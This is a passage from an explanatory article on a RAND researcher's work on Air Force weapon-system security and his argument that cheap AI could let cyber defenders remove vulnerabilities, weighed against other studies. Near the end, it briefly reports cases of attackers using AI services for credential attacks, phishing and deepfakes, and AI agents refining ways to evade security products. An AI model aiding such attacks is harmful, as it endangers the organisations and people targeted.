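Snyder and Heitzenrater acknowledged that their proposals would need more money, dedicated budget lines and more skilled staff, and compared the expense to what the Air Force already accepts for flight safety. But they gave no spending figures, which is a noticeable gap given that Heitzenrater's doctorate was about the price of security.

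A policy review can identify missing or conflicting rules, but not how often wings ignore the rules or manage well without them. Snyder and Heitzenrater reported no weapons tests, incident counts or comparisons between programmes that had used systems security engineering and those that hadn't. Their finding that systems security engineering was not yet general practice therefore depends heavily on their own judgement. Outsiders can't fully check that finding because several of the Air Force documents the pair cited are not public.

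Other research supports their account of the problem. The U.S. Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) that the Department of Defense had been late to prioritize the security of weapons. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) concluded that the department has long struggled to obtain software with assured security. Neither finding shows that cyber separability or a maintenance-style support system would work.

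Earlier RAND work agrees more closely with the 2024 report, but it is less independent because Snyder led it. *Cybersecurity of Air Force Weapon Systems* (Snyder, Powers and colleagues, 2015) found that monitoring and feedback were incomplete and poorly coordinated. *Wing-Level Mission Assurance for a Cyber-Contested Environment* (Snyder, Mayer and colleagues, 2021) made recommendations on technical orders and tailored training for mission defense teams. Heitzenrater co-wrote neither report, so he was joining research that Snyder had been pursuing for years. The 2024 report's main addition was to combine these concerns in one engineering plan for a weapon's whole life.

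### Air Force supply chains

*Exploring Options to Improve Supply Chain Operations* (Leftwich, Goldfeld and colleagues, 14 March 2024) is the other known RAND report by Heitzenrater that isn't about AI. It studies forecasts of demand for aircraft spare parts, the automation of office work and the risk of cyber tampering. Heitzenrater is the fourth of nine authors. Who wrote which part is undocumented, though the tampering work is closest to Heitzenrater's field.

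On spare parts, the researchers found no single best forecasting method and could not tell whether poor forecasts were keeping aircraft on the ground. They advised the Air Force to work out what better forecasts would be worth before spending more on them.

The automation part dealt with "bots", programs that carry out repetitive computer tasks such as copying figures from one system to another. Leftwich and colleagues thought the Air Force could use more of them, but doubted that its staff had the skills to get the full benefit. Bots also bring security risks. An attacker who steals the login details of a bot that can change stock records could alter those records too. The researchers recommended common standards and centralised management for bots, and more money for bot security.

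The researchers identified three main routes for tampering: the software supply chain, vulnerabilities in the software itself, and stolen or misused credentials. The existing controls at the Air Force's logistics headquarters mostly detected tampering and were unlikely to limit it enough. The researchers recommended adding a risk analysis that accounts for which information matters most to a mission, and updating it whenever the Air Force adopts new technology or changes how it handles information.

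## What has Heitzenrater argued about AI and cybersecurity?

Heitzenrater has argued that advanced AI could shift the economics of cybersecurity in defenders' favour by making it cheap to find and fix vulnerabilities. The case is strongest for a software company that can afford the best AI and fixes the flaws it finds, and much weaker for organisations that install updates slowly. In March 2026, security executives warned that AI was finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them.

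Heitzenrater made the argument in a 2025 RAND perspective, a short paper giving an expert's view of a policy question. He and six colleagues put more emphasis on surviving cyber attacks in a longer RAND report on AI and warfare, published in January 2026.

### The case for the defender

Security specialists have long thought that attackers have the easier job, since a defender has to protect everything and an attacker needs only one way in. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, made a well-known version of this argument in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001). He argued that a defender with far more staff and money than the attacker will find far more flaws, but may still miss the one the attacker found.

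Heitzenrater assumes that a system has a finite number of vulnerabilities. He argues that if AI makes them cheap to find and fix, defenders could remove enough of them that attackers would run short of flaws to exploit. Each repair is permanent, and an attacker who knows about a flaw gains nothing from it once the defender has found and fixed it.

Heitzenrater attached three conditions to this. Defenders need AI as good as the attackers', institutions must remain stable, and organisations must be able to afford the technology. So the perspective describes what could happen under favourable conditions, and attackers could still do better in the meantime.

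### How much of the stock must a defender remove?

Suppose a system has 25 million lines of code and one vulnerability for every 20,000 lines, or 1,250 in all. An attacker has found one of them. A defender who finds one at random has a 1 in 1,250 chance, or 0.08%, of finding the same one, while a defender who finds 1,000 different vulnerabilities at random has an 80% chance.

The attacker already has the flaw, so only the defender's search is uncertain and the 1 in 1,250 chance should not be squared. Squaring it, as if both sides still had to find the flaw, would put the defender's chance after 1,000 finds at 0.064% and make a well-funded defender look helpless without AI. On the correct figures, such a defender already does fairly well against an attacker with a single flaw, so AI can improve its chances less.

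The defender's main difficulty is with attackers who hold several flaws, because one remaining flaw may be enough for an attack. The table gives the chance that the defender has removed all ten flaws an attacker holds, assuming every flaw is equally easy to find. A random search needs more finds than there are flaws, because it keeps turning up ones the defender has already seen.

| Flaws removed | Share of the 1,250 | Random finds needed, on average | Chance that all ten are gone |
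|---|---|---|---|
| 625 | 50% | 870 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 2,010 | 11% |
| 1,188 | 95% | 3,750 | 60% |
| 1,237 | 99% | 5,660 | 90% |
| 1,250 | 100% | 9,640 | 100% |

The last 13 flaws take about 4,000 finds, some 40% of the total effort. At $10,000 a find, clearing the system would cost $96 million, and few owners would pay to find those last flaws. At $100 a find, it would cost less than $1 million. This is the best reason to think cheap AI could change the defender's position, since it would make a nearly complete search affordable for the first time.

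Real searches aren't random, however. Two sides with similar AI will probably find many of the same flaws first, which helps a defender who repairs them quickly. The argument depends on both sides having equal AI, because an attacker with a better model may find flaws that the defender's model can't detect, however much the defender spends.

Some evidence on how often two parties find the same flaw predates modern AI. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied a private collection of zero-days, vulnerabilities that the software's maker doesn't know about. They estimated that after a year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of a given stockpile. In the example above, everyone else together would have found about 71 of the 1,250. AI would have to raise this rate a great deal to make attackers' stockpiles unreliable.

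### Flaws that come back, and attacks that need none

The number of flaws in software is finite at any moment, but developers keep adding code that can contain new ones. If updates introduce 20 flaws a month and the defender removes 10% of the flaws present each month, the number settles at about 200. Removing half of them each month brings it down to about 40. Better searching therefore lowers the risk but doesn't end it, unless developers also use AI to check new code before release. Checking code at that stage would fit the case for early spending in Heitzenrater's thesis.

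Firefox gives mixed evidence on whether a stock of vulnerabilities can run low. Experts have examined the browser for many years, and the older study cited in the thesis found no decline in its rate of new vulnerabilities. More recently, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, and Mozilla, which makes the browser, rated 14 of them as high severity. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI-found flaws, cites this as one of the results that intensified the debate over AI and security. The finds show that many serious flaws had survived earlier searches, but not how many are left. One would also expect a run of discoveries when a better tool is first used on an old stock.

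Some attacks don't depend on a flaw in the code. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in February 2026 an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack with stolen login details. The targeted devices had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity. GAO also reported that AI can be used to produce high-quality phishing messages and deepfakes, which work by fooling people.

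### The cost of searching everything

Attackers and defenders may have access to the same AI but face very different costs. Caleb Withers (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), accepted that AI has traditionally helped defenders scale up their work and respond to attacks in real time. But the most capable models were becoming more expensive to run, and Withers warned that defenders might not be able to afford to use them on everything an attacker could target.

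Suppose using an AI that never misses a flaw costs $10 per thousand lines checked. Checking the whole 25-million-line system would cost the defender $250,000. An attacker who starts at a random point would find a first flaw after about 20,000 lines, for $200. The defender pays 1,250 times as much, whatever the price per line.

A lower price doesn't change that ratio, but it can still help the defender, who only needs the check to cost less than the losses it prevents. For a program with millions of users, a $250,000 check would be easy to justify. At a hundred times that price, or $25 million, only the largest companies could consider it. Heitzenrater acknowledges the problem CNAS raises by making affordable adoption a condition, but the condition doesn't solve it.

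Software companies can spread the cost of checking their products over all their customers, but a hospital that runs hundreds of products from different suppliers can't check them all, and may have no right to see the code. The hospital's benefit depends on whether its suppliers do the checking.

### Finding flaws faster than fixing them

Heitzenrater's argument depends on defenders fixing flaws as well as finding them, and the 2026 evidence is least favourable on this point. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* treats the rate at which defenders turn AI-found bugs into accepted fixes as the most important measure. An AI initially produces only a candidate report, and someone has to confirm that the bug is real, show that it matters, write a fix and get the software's maintainers to accept it. A proof of concept, which demonstrates that an attack works, can speed this up by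 convincing maintainers that a bug deserves their time.

Otto (2026) interviewed the security executives Kevin Mandia, Morgan Adamski and Alex Stamos for *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*. They thought that by March 2026 AI was finding bugs faster than anyone could fix them, and that most organisations were unprepared. People in the security business have some interest in alarming their customers, so their warnings are weaker evidence than counts of repairs would be.

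A project that receives 50 valid reports of flaws a week and fixes 20 will have a backlog of 1,560 unrepaired flaws after a year. Making flaws easier to find increases the backlog, while doubling the rate of repair would cut it to 520. Attackers with similar AI can find many of the same flaws on their own, so equal access to AI helps defenders who repair quickly but endangers those who don't.

A defender of Heitzenrater's argument could reply that AI can also write repairs. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, urges the United States to use the most advanced models to find flaws and repair them quickly. But a bad repair can break a working product, so maintainers have reason to check each one. Many maintainers are volunteers, and they have more to review when AI writes more repairs.

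### Organisations that patch slowly

Even a finished software fix protects only the organisations that install it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) is about "trailing-edge organizations", which rely on old software, have few security staff and struggle to install patches quickly. Some of them may have reasonably judged that attackers wouldn't bother with them. The paper argues that this judgement becomes less safe as AI makes each additional attack cheaper. If a break-in would earn a criminal $2,000 but takes $5,000 worth of work, the firm is safe without doing anything. If AI reduces the work to $500, the firm becomes a target even though its own systems haven't changed.

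Heitzenrater's 2016 model with Böhme and Simpson gives a similar result. In its main example, only 11 of 25 possible weaknesses were cheap enough to be worth exploiting. If AI halved every attack cost, all 25 would be worth exploiting. With the eight reviews and 24 tests before release that did best among the paper's examples, halving attack costs would raise the number from three to ten. Reviews and tests before release would still help a great deal, but the defender would need more of them.

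Published repairs can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed and then attack anyone still running the old one. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* predicts that AI will shorten the time this takes, so that slow organisations would have to become faster than today's best defenders. None of Heitzenrater's three conditions quite covers this problem, because a firm that can afford good AI may still be unable to restart a factory's computers every week to install repairs.

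### Who gains first?

Most of the 2026 assessments conclude that attackers are likely to benefit from AI sooner than defenders. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) concluded that near-term advances would probably favour attackers by shortening key stages of an attack. Attackers can try a new tool immediately and lose little if it fails, whereas a company has to test a tool before trusting it with live systems.

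This is compatible with Heitzenrater's argument, because the National Academies also saw long-term potential for defence. Giovanni Vigna, who directs a research institute on AI and cyber threats, said when the study came out that AI "may shift the advantage to the defenders", given investment and collaboration. The National Academies called for better software, faster responses to threats and more sharing of threat intelligence. Their optimism, like Heitzenrater's, depends on institutions doing things that many have so far been slow to do.

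If defenders have better AI than attackers for a while, that would be the cheapest time to fix old flaws, but it may be short. How long it lasts may depend on who else gets the best models. CSIS noted that most assessments expected China to have models with similar cyber abilities within a year, if it didn't already. Access within friendly countries is also a problem. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* argues that defenders can't safely depend on a few leading companies, so they need open-weight models, which they can download and run themselves.

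Lennart Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, reached the same conclusion as Heitzenrater for a different reason. Maschmeyer expects AI to favour defence because it is good at detection and poor at deception, which intruders need to stay hidden. This argument doesn't depend on anyone fixing thousands of flaws. However, GAO described a case from June 2026 in which an attacker set several AI agents to test malicious code against different security products and refine ways of evading them. One case doesn't settle whether AI is poor at deception, but it shows an attacker using AI for a task that Maschmeyer thinks it does badly.

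### Proving that software is correct

Heitzenrater's proposed uses of AI include formal methods, which could avoid some of the problems with searching for flaws. A search finds flaws one at a time and can't show that none remain. A mathematical proof that a program never reads outside its own memory, for example, rules out every flaw of that kind at once, including any that an attacker has already found and kept secret.

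The obstacle has been cost. The original proof for seL4, the operating-system core that Heitzenrater examined in the thesis, cost about $389,000 per thousand lines of code. At that rate, proving a system of 25 million lines would cost $9.7 billion. If AI made proofs a hundred times cheaper, the cost would be $97 million, still a lot but affordable for a major operating system. Proofs also suit AI unusually well because a simple checking program can verify every step, so engineers don't have to trust the model that wrote the proof.

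Anyone relying on a proof that software is secure still has to trust the specification, the statement of what the software should do. If the specification leaves out a requirement, the proof can be valid and the software still insecure. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* says that some well-equipped companies may be able to verify their software, but that most firms are far from that position. Old code is a particular problem because there may be no record of what it was meant to do.

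### Cyber attack in a future war

Heitzenrater considered the military side in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), written with six RAND colleagues: Zachary Burdette, David Frelinger, Edward Geist, Jacob Heim, Karl Mueller and Dwight Phillips. They divided warfare into four competitions: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. They called their assessment preliminary.

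Burdette and colleagues asked what happens when human brainpower is no longer a bottleneck, according to ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots*. In cyber conflict, a shortage of skilled people has limited both attackers and defenders. Burdette and colleagues concluded that the U.S. military should look for ways to use AI that "leverage mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience". Mission command means telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how.

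The choice of resilience contrasts with Heitzenrater's perspective of the year before, which was about removing vulnerabilities. A military has good reason to plan for attacks that succeed, because its enemies can save their best zero-days for a war, and the military may not learn of them until then.

Another RAND author, Michael Sulmeyer, has stressed the danger from attackers more strongly. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026), Sulmeyer observed that publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of strategic expectations. He attributed this mainly to a shortage of experts, which AI would relieve. If that is right, countries could face more ambitious attacks even as their software improves, because attackers who once had enough experts for one major operation could run several.

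In that case, the dissimilar backup computers that Snyder and Heitzenrater recommended would become more valuable. Suppose AI raises an attacker's chance of disabling a flight computer from 10% to 30%. With an identical backup, the chance of losing both computers also rises from 10% to 30%. With an equally strong backup whose weaknesses are unrelated, it rises from 1% to only 9%. The reduction in risk from using a different backup therefore grows from 9 percentage points to 21, provided that AI doesn't also make it easier to find a weakness the two designs share.
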